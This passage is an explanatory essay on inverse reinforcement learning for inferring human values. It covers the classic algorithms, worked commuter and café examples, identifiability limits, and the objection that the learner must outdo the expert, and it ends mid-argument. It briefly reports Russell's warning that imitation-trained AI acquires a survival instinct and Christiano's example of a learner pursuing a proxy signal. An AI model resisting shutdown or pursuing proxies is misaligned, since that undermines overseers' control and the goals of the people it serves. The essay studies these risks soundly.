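# Inverse reinforcement learning as a way to learn human values, and whether the learner must be smarter than the expert

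## What inverse reinforcement learning is, and why it was proposed for learning human values

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behavior. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, posed it in 1998. Engineers have since used it to model drivers and train robots, and Russell and others have proposed it as a way for AI systems to learn human values.

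People solve small versions of the problem every day. Suppose a woman drives past the motorway ramp every morning and takes a slower road along the river to work. The motorway takes 20 minutes when clear, but one morning in five it jams and the trip takes 50 minutes, 30 of them at a standstill. The river road always takes 30 minutes. A neighbour who knows all this might conclude that she hates sitting in traffic, or that she likes the river.

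Researchers describe a choice like hers as a Markov decision process, a model in which what happens next depends only on the present situation and on what the agent does. A *state* is her situation at one moment: the junction she has reached, the time, the traffic. An *action* is something she can do there, such as turning onto the ramp. The *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state after each action, and the one-in-five chance of a jam is part of it. The *reward function* gives each state or action a number for how desirable it is, say minus 1 for every minute on the road; it is the formal stand-in for what she values. The *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are, so that a delay next week weighs less than a delay now. Her *policy* is the rule that fixes what she does, or with what probability, in every state.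 The *value of an action*, written Q, is the total discounted reward she can expect if she takes that action now and chooses as well as possible from then on. In symbols, for a state *s* and an action *a*:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Here R is the reward function, γ is the discount factor, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and V(s′) is the value of the best action available in s′. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the standard definitions in full.

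The trip is short enough that we can ignore discounting. If every minute has a value of −1 to her, the motorway is worth −(0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50) = −26 and the river road −30, so she would take the motorway if she cared only about time. But she takes the river road. Suppose each minute at a standstill lowers the value by an extra *c*. The motorway involves 6 such minutes on average, so its value falls to −26 − 6*c*, and the river road is better if *c* is above two thirds. Her choice therefore makes sense if she minds a stationary minute at least 1.7 times as much as a moving one. It makes just as much sense if she has no special dislike of jams but enjoys the view, and that enjoyment is worth a little over 0.13 a minute.

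### The problem Russell posed

In Russell's version of the problem, everything in that description is given except the reward function. *Towards Sample-Efficiency and Generalization of Transfer and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a literature review, describes his task as finding the reward function from an agent's behaviour over time and a model of its environment. Researchers call the observed agent the *expert*, even when it makes mistakes, and the system that observes it the *learner*. The learner usually works from *demonstrations*, which are recorded sequences of situations and the expert's actions in them, and looks for the reward function that best explains them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer instead supplies the reward function, and the machine finds a policy that earns as much reward as possible.

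Others had asked this kind of question before Russell. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the problem as the same one that control engineers, beginning with Rudolf Kalman in 1964, call inverse optimal control and economists call structural estimation. Economists and cognitive scientists tend to study the recovered reward for its own sake, while machine-learning researchers more often use it to get a machine to perform the task.

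Russell had two uses in mind for IRL. The first was scientific, since nobody can look up the reward function of a person or an animal, and a plausible one is hard to write down. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and songbird vocalisation as examples. A biologist may be sure that nectar and flying distance both matter to a bee without knowing how much farther it would fly for an extra drop of nectar. IRL offers a way to estimate this trade-off from the bee's flights. The second use was practical: a machine could learn a skill from someone who has it, as an apprentice does. Andrew Ng and Russell named the same two uses in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which presented the first algorithms for the problem. They also found that a large set of reward functions fits any given policy, as the example of the commuter's jams and river view suggests.

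### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

In *imitation learning*, a machine learns to reproduce an expert's actions without inferring anything about goals. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, uses the example of a learner that sees routes through a city. An imitator learns to turn right at a particular intersection, whereas an IRL learner looks for a reward function that accounts for the turn. Ng and Russell justified this less direct approach on the grounds that a reward function defines a task better than a policy does, because it is more "succinct, robust, and transferable". They described this as a presupposition of the whole field of reinforcement learning, so it needs some support.

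One argument for learning a reward function is that it can remain useful when the environment changes. If the council closes the river road, a record of the commuter's turns becomes useless, but a learner that knows how much she minds delays and jams can rank the remaining roads. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, argue that even a slight change in the transition function can make a learned policy unusable while the reward function still applies. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a test by Justin Fu and colleagues, who trained a simulated four-legged "ant" and then disabled two of its legs. An ant trained to match the expert's behaviour failed completely. When the researchers instead retrained the ant on a reward function they had already learned from the demonstrations, it developed a new crawling gait.

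Economists rely on the same property when they forecast how people will respond to an untried policy. Denmark has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that past data contain almost no evidence of how Danes would behave under a lower tax. Rawat and Rust report that Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed how the same people would behave under other taxes. In their model, combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol made most citizens better off, raised revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. No one has checked these simulated results against an actual reform, but a model that only reproduced past purchases could not have generated them.

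Transfer works only if the learner has the right reward, or one close enough. Offered a third road that is dull, never jammed and takes 28 minutes, the commuter will switch if she hates traffic jams but stay on her current road if she likes the river. Both explanations fitted her old behaviour perfectly. Rawat and Rust give the general result that reward functions that produce identical behaviour under one set of transition probabilities can produce different behaviour under another. The theorem behind the ant's method guarantees a transferable reward only when each action's outcome is certain and the reward depends on the state alone, and few human choices meet those conditions.

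IRL could also allow a learner to do better than the expert. In chess, where the reward is known (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), programs that trained by playing against themselves have surpassed the best human players. A learner that had inferred a reward from demonstrations could in principle optimise it in the same way. Suppose the learner concludes that the commuter hates jams, and it has live traffic reports. It can send her onto the motorway on the four mornings in five when the road is clear and along the river on the fifth. Her average trip drops from 30 minutes to 22, and she never sits in a jam. An imitator would keep her on the river road every day. But if she takes the river road for the view, the learner will have mistaken her preference for an error, and the shorter trip may not be an improvement.

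Ng and Russell's earliest formulation avoided this difficulty by assuming that the observed behaviour is optimal, which leaves a learner in the same environment nothing to improve on. Jordan Alexander, in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), points out that a human expert's policy will rarely be the best one available, and that Ng and Russell listed suboptimal behaviour as an important open problem. To surpass the expert, a learner has to count some of what the expert does as a mistake, and sceptics of IRL dispute that it can.

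### From driving to human values

The case for using IRL to learn human values starts from the fact that people are bad at writing down what they want. In *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a December 2022 column for Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the story of a programmer who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper, and the robot learned to drive backwards. Specifying the reward more carefully does not necessarily solve the problem. Arora and Doshi consider a reward for merging onto a motorway that gives a point whenever the car matches its speed to the traffic more closely. This leaves out the distance to the cars in front and behind, and each addition needs tuning against the rest. Alexander asks his readers to imagine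 deciding exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose driving as an example because the hard part is specifying how the things a driver cares about trade off against one another. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a lecture at Brown University, raises a similar difficulty by asking what anyone is optimising when riding a bicycle.

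Yet people can ride bicycles, and drivers can weigh pedestrians against stop signs. Their behaviour reflects trade-offs that they could not put into numbers. If a machine could recover those trade-offs from the behaviour, nobody would have to write them down. That made IRL an obvious candidate for solving the value alignment problem. Filan (2021), introducing an interview with Russell's student Dylan Hadfield-Menell, describes this problem as designing algorithms that learn and pursue the intended goals of their users, their designers and society in general.

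Russell built a wider proposal on this idea in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). You On AI's *Stuart Russell*, an entry in an online guide, summarises its three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible; it is initially uncertain what they are; and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. The third principle requires IRL or something like it. The uncertainty matters for safety, because a machine that is unsure exactly what people want has a reason to ask before it acts and to let them switch it off. With Hadfield-Menell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, Russell had already modelled the relationship as a game, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which human and machine both receive the human's reward but only the human knows what it is.

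*Narrow* value learning aims to learn what a person wants in a given task, such as getting to work, while *ambitious* value learning aims to learn everything the person values, in enough detail for a machine to act on it in situations nobody has foreseen. IRL has had practical success with the narrow aim. Rawat and Rust describe a route-preference model that Google Maps fitted to 110 million trips, with 360 million parameters covering trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent, and they believe it is the largest published real-world use of IRL. However, the model covers only one kind of decision, and its map and list of possible turns were supplied in advance.

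Nobody can supply such a list for a whole life. *IRL in General Environments*, a short research proposal, observes that typical algorithms assume an environment with finitely many states and often leave open how a machine would turn raw observations into a record of human actions. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to argue that if some human values are truly incommensurable, with no common scale on which to weigh them, then a person has no single "true" utility function. Russell's approach leaves the machine uncertain about which function the human has, but still presupposes that there is one. This seems to me a serious problem for the ambitious aim but a mild one for the narrow aim, because even someone who could never rank liberty against equality can have a settled view about traffic jams.

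Mitchell has a different doubt about the step from tasks to ethics. The writer Brian Christian had suggested that if people can teach a robot the fuzzy notion of a backflip, they might be able to teach it "helpfulness" or "kindness" in the same way. (The backflip trainers picked the better of the robot's attempts from short video clips and demonstrated nothing, so this was IRL only in a loose sense.) Mitchell replies that ethical notions are far more complex and dependent on context than anything machines have mastered through IRL. We want AI systems to be truthful, but we also want them to withhold a truth to protect someone's privacy, avoid an insult or keep a person safe, and there are too many such exceptions to list. She thinks machines must grasp humanlike concepts before anyone can teach them ethical ones. Language models have improved a great deal since she wrote, and a learner that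 has picked up something of what "tactful" means from text is better placed than one that starts with speeds and distances. It would still have to find out how much a particular person cares about tact when it conflicts with candour. Her condition is also milder than the one IRL's defenders and sceptics dispute, because the learner must share the expert's concepts but need not exceed the expert's skill.

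In an interview published as The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* and reported in October 2026 by InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо*, Russell called building machines that know exactly what we want an unattainable goal, and regretted having introduced the term "alignment" for it in 2014. He also told the Estonian public broadcaster, in ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, that no single measure of performance can include everything that matters, so an AI system should never be completely certain of its objective. He criticized imitation more sharply in *‘AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct’*, where he warned Sinha that systems trained to imitate people are acquiring humanlike objectives for themselves, when the point was to further ours. A machine that imitated the commuter, for example, would set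 off for her office itself instead of getting her there. Research on machines that help people achieve their own objectives continues under the name of assistance games, and Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents* lists Russell and Dragan among the researchers and a project on language-model agents among the results.

All of this assumes that a machine can infer people's goals from their behaviour. The central objection to IRL is that a learner can infer an expert's goals, or outperform the expert, only if it is already the more competent of the two. To infer the goals, it must already know which actions serve which goals, and to improve on the expert, it must also recognise the expert's mistakes. Defenders reply that people routinely learn from those who know more than they do.

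## How a reward function is inferred from demonstrations

Whether a learner has to be more competent than the expert depends partly on what it must know and compute to infer a reward. The learner can infer little from a single choice. For example, a man can buy his morning coffee at café A, two blocks from home, or at café B, five blocks away, and each block he walks reduces his reward by 1. One morning he passes A and goes to B. If he made no mistake, the coffee at B must be worth at least 3 more to him than the coffee at A, because the walk is 3 blocks longer. A might be worth 6 to him and B 12, or A nothing and B 100. He may also have made a mistake, for instance if he was on the phone and did not notice A.

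Four papers published between 2000 and 2008 introduced the methods that much of the later work builds on. All four use Russell's version of the problem, in which the learner lacks only the reward function. They differ in how they choose among the reward functions that fit the demonstrations, and in how much error by the expert they allow for.

### Linear constraints and the widest margin

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell assumed that the expert never errs. In the simplest version the learner also knows the expert's whole policy, including what the expert would do in states that never came up. Let the reward depend on the state alone, and relabel the actions so that the expert's choice in every state is *a*₁. Write P with the subscript *a* for the table of transition probabilities under action *a*. The value of a state to someone who follows the expert's policy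 is the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever *a*₁ leads:

$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1}V, \quad\text{so}\quad V = (I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$$

Here I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when *a*₁ leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, works through the proof. Putting the formula for V into that comparison gives a condition on the reward:

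$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \succeq 0 \quad\text{for every other action } a$$

The curved sign means that the inequality holds in every state. Since the learner knows the transition probabilities, each row is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, such as the requirement that B be worth at least 3 more than A. Ordinary linear-programming software can find rewards that satisfy all the rows.

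Unfortunately, as Parr points out, a reward of zero in every state also satisfies them, whatever the expert does. Ng and Russell therefore added a preference among the solutions. They looked for the reward that makes the expert's action beat the next-best action by the widest margin, summed over the states:

$$\max_R \; \sum_s \Big[Q(s,a_1)-\max_{a\neq a_1}Q(s,a)\Big]-\lambda\sum_s |R(s)| \quad\text{with } |R(s)|\le R_{\max}$$

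Without the cap, the learner could widen the margin indefinitely by making the rewards larger. The penalty, weighted by λ, favours rewards that are zero in most states.

The café example shows how much the inferred reward depends on this preference. Suppose the learner knows how much the man dislikes walking, allows each coffee a value between −20 and 20, and sets a light penalty, with λ below 1. It then gets the widest margin by giving B the value 20 and A the value −20, so the man appears to loathe a café that he only walked past. With λ above 1, the learner infers a gap of exactly 3 between the two values, the smallest that explains his choice. His behavior is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the programmer's choice of λ.

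The paper's two other algorithms need less information. One handles infinitely many states by writing the reward as a weighted sum of known quantities and checking the inequalities only at a sample of states. It penalises violations instead of forbidding them, because there may be no weighted sum that makes the expert optimal. The other uses recorded trajectories when the full policy is unavailable. Parr considers this last algorithm impractical, but an important first step.

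### Matching the expert without finding the true reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that a learner that only wants to perform as well as the expert can get by without the true reward. They described each state by a list of *features*, numbers that record what a driver might care about, such as the lane the car is in and whether it has just hit something. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights *w*. The expected reward of a policy π then splits into two parts:

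$$E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w\cdot\phi(s_t)\Big] = w\cdot\mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi)=E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\Big]$$

In this formula, φ(s) is the list of features of state *s*, and μ(π), the policy's *feature expectations*, is the average discounted total of each feature under the policy. Because μ doesn't depend on the weights, two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same reward whatever the weights are. A learner can therefore match the expert's performance without knowing the reward, as long as it matches the expert's feature expectations, which it can estimate by averaging over the demonstrations.

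To find a matching policy, the learner goes round a loop:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Guess a reward: find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise plan: compute the best policy for the guessed reward.
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, add it to the list and return to step 2.

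The first policy is random and might crash constantly. The expert crashes less, so the next guess at the reward function penalises crashes. The best policy for that guess might avoid crashes by driving along the verge. The expert stays on the road, so the following guess penalises the verge as well. Step 4 solves a complete planning problem in every round, and the objection to IRL will depend partly on the computation this requires.

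Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds, and that the number of demonstrations it needs grows with the number of features, not with the number of states. This matters because a realistic environment has far more states than anyone could demonstrate. They tested the method on simulated grids of 128 by 128 squares, where moves failed 30 per cent of the time. Each grid was divided into 64 regions, only a few of which carried any reward. The IRL learner came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. A learner that copied the expert's action wherever it had seen one, and acted at random elsewhere, needed far more.

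For the driving experiment, one of the two researchers drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" style avoided collisions and preferred the right lane to the middle and the middle to the left. The "nasty" style hit as many cars as possible. After 30 rounds, the researchers picked one of the resulting policies for each style, and each resembled its demonstration. The nasty demonstration had a collision score of 0.117 and the learned policy 0.133, while the nice demonstration scored zero and the learned policy 0.0001.

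The weights behind these policies make rough sense. Collisions have a weight of −0.077 for the nice driver and 0.234 for the nasty one. But the nice driver's weights for the middle and left lanes are nearly equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077, although the driver meant to prefer the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng warn that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano points out that what Abbeel and Ng call a reward function need not be the one the expert really has. He prefers to call it a classifier, because step 2 finds whatever best distinguishes the expert from the learner's own attempts. Abbeel and Ng observe that the calculation is the same as training a support vector machine, a standard tool for sorting examples into two classes. Christiano imagines a video game in which the human player sometimes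 collects a star but the learner cannot. Collecting stars then becomes the best sign of a human player, and a learner trained on that sign may pursue stars and score very few points.

He concludes that the method is a form of imitation, which can never do better than the expert and reproduces every quirk that the features can measure. This is true of a policy that matches the expert's feature expectations. The loop also produces a list of policies, one of which may happen to beat the expert, but a person has to pick it out. Umar Syed and Robert Schapire later recast the loop as a game whose solution can outperform the expert. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying to maximise a reward, "without necessarily succeeding", and a learner that watches a poor driver ends up driving about as poorly. The driving experiment is therefore good evidence that the method can pass on a skill,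 but weak evidence that it can find out what someone values.

### Bayesian inference and the careless walker

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), kept all the candidate rewards and gave each one a probability. The learner begins with a prior, which says how plausible each reward is before any observation, and updates it with every action the expert takes. For this it needs to know how likely each action would be if a given reward were the true one. Ramachandran and Amir assumed that the expert is trying to maximise reward and follows a fixed policy, but sometimes slips:

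$$P(a\mid s,R)=\frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a,R)}}{\sum_{b}e^{\alpha Q^*(s,b,R)}}$$

Q\* is the value of an action, as defined earlier, when R is the reward. An expert who fits this formula is *Boltzmann-rational*: better actions are exponentially more probable, so costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The number α measures how reliable the expert is. At zero the expert acts at random, and as α grows the expert approaches perfection. Multiplying the probabilities of all the observed actions and applying Bayes' theorem gives the posterior, the probability of each reward in the light of the demonstrations:

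$$P(R\mid \text{demonstrations})\;\propto\; e^{\alpha\sum_i Q^*(s_i,a_i,R)}\,P(R)$$

The learner has two hypotheses about how much the man values coffee at A and at B, and it gives them equal probability before it observes him walk to B. On hypothesis 1, coffee is worth 10 to him at A and 6 at B. Subtracting the effort of walking leaves 8 for A and 1 for B, so going to B was a bad mistake. On hypothesis 2, coffee is worth 6 at A and 12 at B, which leaves 4 and 7 after the same subtraction, so he chose well.

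| α | Chance that he picks B on hypothesis 1 | Chance that he picks B on hypothesis 2 | Probability of hypothesis 2 once he has picked B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.029 | 0.818 | 0.965 |
| 0.1 | 0.332 | 0.574 | 0.634 |

If the learner assumes that he chooses fairly carefully, one observation makes hypothesis 2 almost certain, but if it assumes that he chooses carelessly, the same observation raises the probability only from 0.5 to about 0.63. The learner cannot tell from the walk itself which value of α is right.

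The choice of α can also change which action the learner takes. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a learner that is unsure of the reward loses least, on average, by acting on the mean of the posterior. Suppose an app must choose which café to send the man to the next morning. With α at 0.5, the mean value of a trip is 6.8 for B and 4.1 for A, so the app sends him to B. With α at 0.1, the means are 4.8 for B and 5.5 for A. The app then sends him to A, the café he has just walked past, because he would lose 7 by going to B if hypothesis 1 is true but only 3 by going to A if hypothesis 2 is true. A second morning at B would change the recommendation, and after six mornings the app would be about as confident as the learner with the higher α was after one. More data can make up for an α that is set too low, provided the man's mistakes are independent of one another, which they wouldn't be if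 he missed café A every day because scaffolding hid its sign.

When there are too many possible reward functions to list, Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm samples them. It starts from a random reward function, proposes a small change, and accepts or rejects the change with a probability that depends on how the posterior probabilities of the current and proposed functions compare. Over many steps, it visits each reward function roughly in proportion to its posterior probability, so the average of the visited functions estimates the posterior mean. If a proposed change alters the best policy, the algorithm computes the new policy starting from the old one.

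Ramachandran and Amir compared this method with Ng and Russell's in random environments of 10 to 1,000 states. They used two imperfect experts, one that had stopped learning before it reached the best policy and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian learner's rewards were closer to the true ones, and its policies lost less reward. Neither expert made mistakes as the Boltzmann formula describes, so at least in these tests, a roughly correct error model was better than none. Ramachandran and Amir also showed that the earlier method is a special case of theirs. If the expert is perfect and the learner knows the whole policy, Ng and Russell's answer is the most probable reward under a prior that favours rewards near zero, and the programmer's λ represents a belief about the expert.

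### Maximum entropy and the taxis of Pittsburgh

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to matching feature totals, but wanted a rule for choosing among the many ways to match them. Their rule was the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most spread-out probability distribution that agrees with the data, so that the model expresses no preference the data do not require. When every action has a certain outcome, this gives a probability for each whole path ζ:

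$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

Here *f* is the list of feature totals along the path, θ the list of weights, and Z a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path's probability rises exponentially with its reward. To fit the weights, the learner compares the expert's average feature totals with those the model predicts. If the drivers cover more miles of motorway than predicted, the learner raises the weight on motorways, and it stops adjusting when the totals agree. When outcomes are certain, this search cannot get stuck on weights that are only locally best. It produces one set of weights and a probability for every path, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of matching the expert's performance still holds.

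The maximum-entropy formula looks like Ramachandran and Amir's, but it assigns different probabilities to the expert's behavior. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes between two places, two of which share their first stretch of road. A model that applies the Boltzmann formula at each junction gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. In the junction-by-junction model, the best route may not be the most probable one because of where the roads fork.

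Ziebart and colleagues used GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. Their map had over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible transitions between them. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns, and assumed that all the drivers weighted these features the same way. They discarded trips that were too short, too noisy or too circular, fitted the weights to a fifth of the rest, and tested them on the other 7,403 trips.

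Given only the start and destination, the model's most likely route matched, on average, 78.8 per cent of the distance the driver actually drove. Routes chosen for speed alone matched 72.4 per cent, and those from the junction-by-junction Boltzmann model matched 77.3 per cent. The gains were statistically significant but modest, since the speed-only routes already matched most of the distance without any information about the drivers' tastes. The test also measured only how well the weights predict routes. It cannot distinguish a driver who avoids left turns because he hates them from one who avoids them because he wrongly believes they are slow.

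### Neural networks and language models

Both Abbeel and Ng and Ziebart and colleagues relied on someone to list the right features in advance, but a neural network can learn them instead. Parr explains that the maximum-entropy method works with any reward formula that the learner can adjust smoothly, so a network that reads the raw state can replace the weighted sum. The learner alternates between raising the reward of what the expert did, relative to what its own policy does, and improving the policy. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, trains two networks against each other. One learns to tell the learner's actions from the expert's, and the other learns to act so that the first can't tell them apart. This is Abbeel and Ng's loop with a far more flexible classifier, and Christiano's remark applies to it even more strongly.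 If training succeeds completely, the first network gives the same output for every action, which leaves no reward to carry over to a new environment.

Researchers have recently applied the same idea to language models. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word, and a demonstration is a good answer written by a person. The usual first step in training is to imitate such answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a result that the bound on the losses from plain imitation grows with the square of the task's length. An imitator that makes a mistake ends up in a situation that no demonstration covers, where it is likely to make another. The paper describes an alternative that trains a reward function to distinguish people's answers from the model's, and trains the model to reduce the difference. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language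 Model Post-Training* (2025), a review, treats alignment more generally as a form of IRL, because developers have to build the reward from human data before they can optimise it.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, returned to a short list of features so that people could read the resulting reward. Their method compares demonstrations with the model's own answers on a few properties of the whole response. The learned reward improved answers when they used it to choose among several drafts and for further training, even in models already trained by imitation. They also got a single model to adapt its answers to the preferences of different audiences. But this reward, too, reflects the difference between people and the current model. If the model is already as polite as the people who wrote the demonstrations, politeness doesn't distinguish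 them, so it will get little weight however much those people care about it.

### Why a perfect expert still leaves the reward open

Which reward the expert is pursuing remains ambiguous even when the expert is perfect and the learner has seen what the expert does in every state. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) review the usual ways of picking one reward, including margins, Bayesian inference and maximum entropy, and conclude that none of them is guaranteed to find the true one.

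The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. The probabilistic methods can rule it out because they assume an expert with that reward would act at random, whereas real demonstrations show a pattern.

Rescaling is harder to rule out. Multiplying every reward by 10 does not change the best policy, and neither does adding the same amount to every state's reward in a task that never ends. The Boltzmann formula does not help, because it contains only the product of α and the values, so a person who cares five times as much about coffee and is five times as careless will make the same choices with the same frequencies.

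The largest family of alternatives comes from *potential shaping*. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ like this:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a)+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Suppose a bench on the way to café B has a potential of 4 and everything else has a potential of zero. Ignoring discounting, the man now gains 4 when he reaches the bench and loses 4 when he leaves it. The gain and loss cancel on every route that passes the bench, so his choice of café stays the same. A learner could conclude that he loves arriving at the bench and hates leaving it, and nothing he does would contradict this.

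Cao, Cohen and Szpruch worked out in 2021 exactly how much freedom this leaves. They considered an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping choices varied, which leads to Boltzmann-style behaviour. In the form that Rolland and colleagues give, every reward that produces the policy π can be written as

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

where λ is now the size of the bonus and *v* is any function of the state at all. The learner can read the first term off the behaviour. The rest is free, one number for every state, so without further assumptions the map of Pittsburgh would leave over 300,000 numbers undetermined. Ziebart and colleagues avoided this only by insisting that 22 features explain everything.

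The first term depends on how often the expert takes each action, so an expert who varies reveals more than one who always does the same thing. If the man went to B on 82 mornings in 100 and the learner somehow knew that α was 0.5, it could work out that going to B is worth 3 more to him than going to A. If he always chose the better option, he would go to B every morning whether the difference was 3 or 300, and the learner could not tell how large it was.

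As with the commuter's dull third road, the wrong reward does harm only when the environment changes. A learner might have recorded the gain of 4 as a reward for turning left at the pharmacy, which used to lead to the bench. If roadworks now divert people who turn left, they still collect the 4 but never reach the bench, where they would have lost it again. The learner would recommend turning left for no reason the man would recognise.

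### What further environments can settle

A change of environment exposes a wrong reward, so a learner that sees the same expert in several environments can rule out rewards that explain the expert's behavior in only some of them. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh studied a learner that acts for one person in a series of tasks. The person's reward in each task has a known part, such as getting the car parked, and an unknown part that stays the same across tasks, such as courtesy to other drivers. No single task can identify the unknown part, but a learner that is allowed to design the tasks can find it quickly.

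The learner can measure how strongly an expert prefers one option by adding a known reward to the other and seeing whether the choice changes. Suppose a man walks to café B instead of café A. If he still goes to B when offered a voucher worth 2 at A, but goes to A when the voucher is worth 4, the trip to B is worth between 2 and 4 more to him. Offering a voucher worth 3 would halve that range. The voucher also provides a fixed unit, which removes the ambiguity of scale. Amin and colleagues arrange the tasks so that each demonstration halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once. If the rewards lie between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations narrow each of them to a range of about 0.002, however many states there are. A constant added to every state's reward remains undetermined, but it never affects a choice.

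Nobody can rearrange a person's life in this way, so Amin and colleagues also considered tasks that arrive in any order, even the least helpful one. The learner keeps a set of rewards that are still possible and acts on the one at the centre. When it does noticeably worse than the person would have, the person shows it the best behaviour, which rules out about half of the set. If the reward has *d* unknown components and the person tolerates losses of up to ε, the learner makes at most order *d*² log(*d*/ε) such mistakes, and no method can guarantee fewer than order *d* log(1/ε). The learner may never find out the true reward, because if the same task comes up for ever, it can repeat what the person showed it the first time.

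These results require the person to notice every serious mistake and then demonstrate the best possible behaviour. They also assume that the learner can compute the best policy for any reward it considers. The learner therefore plans perfectly but depends on the person to show it what to aim for, so neither is more competent in every respect.

A learner that cannot choose the tasks may still be able to observe experts who already act under different conditions. Cao and colleagues showed that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to an added constant. Each expert's demonstrations alone leave one number per state undetermined. But both experts have the same reward, so the two sets of numbers must be consistent with each other, and if the environments differ enough, only a constant remains undetermined.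 Rolland and colleagues developed a test of whether the environments differ enough, which a computer can run on the transition tables before anyone collects data. Restricting the reward to a few known features makes the test easier to pass.

The weak point is the assumption that the experts share a reward. Two commuters in different cities face different roads, but they may also have different preferences, and a learner that attributes the effects of those preferences to the roads will infer the wrong reward. Demonstrations from one person before and after she moves house are better, if the move has not changed her preferences.

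Some researchers compute the whole set of rewards compatible with the demonstrations instead of looking for a single one. *Offline Inverse RL* credits Alberto Maria Metelli and colleagues with recasting the problem this way in 2021. For the man at the café, the set is every pair of values in which B exceeds A by at least 3, and the learner can wait to choose among them until it has to act. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which it never needs to choose, because any reward that fits two experts also produces the best behaviour in a third environment.

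They also prove that the learner cannot infer some rewards, however many experts it observes. This happens when part of the state changes by itself, as the weather and the stock market do for most people. Adding 5 to the commuter's reward on every sunny day, whatever she does, would not change any of her decisions, so the learner cannot tell whether she loves sunshine or hates it. This makes no difference for a learner that only plans her route, but it would matter for a machine that could change things she has never been able to influence, because her behaviour would contain no evidence of how she wants them to be.

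## What the objection claims, and whether the learner must plan as well as the expert

The claim that the learner must be smarter than the expert can mean three different things, and any one of them could be true while the others are false.

The objection can mean that the learner must plan at least as well as the expert, which we can call the planning claim. An action is evidence about a goal only to someone who can see what the action leads to. If seeing this takes as much skill as choosing the action did, a less skilled learner will misread the expert. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) come close to this claim in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* when they object that earlier methods put a "cognitively implausible burden" on the observer, who would have to work out the best plan for every goal the agent might have before the agent moved. They were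 criticizing particular methods, and they proposed a remedy.

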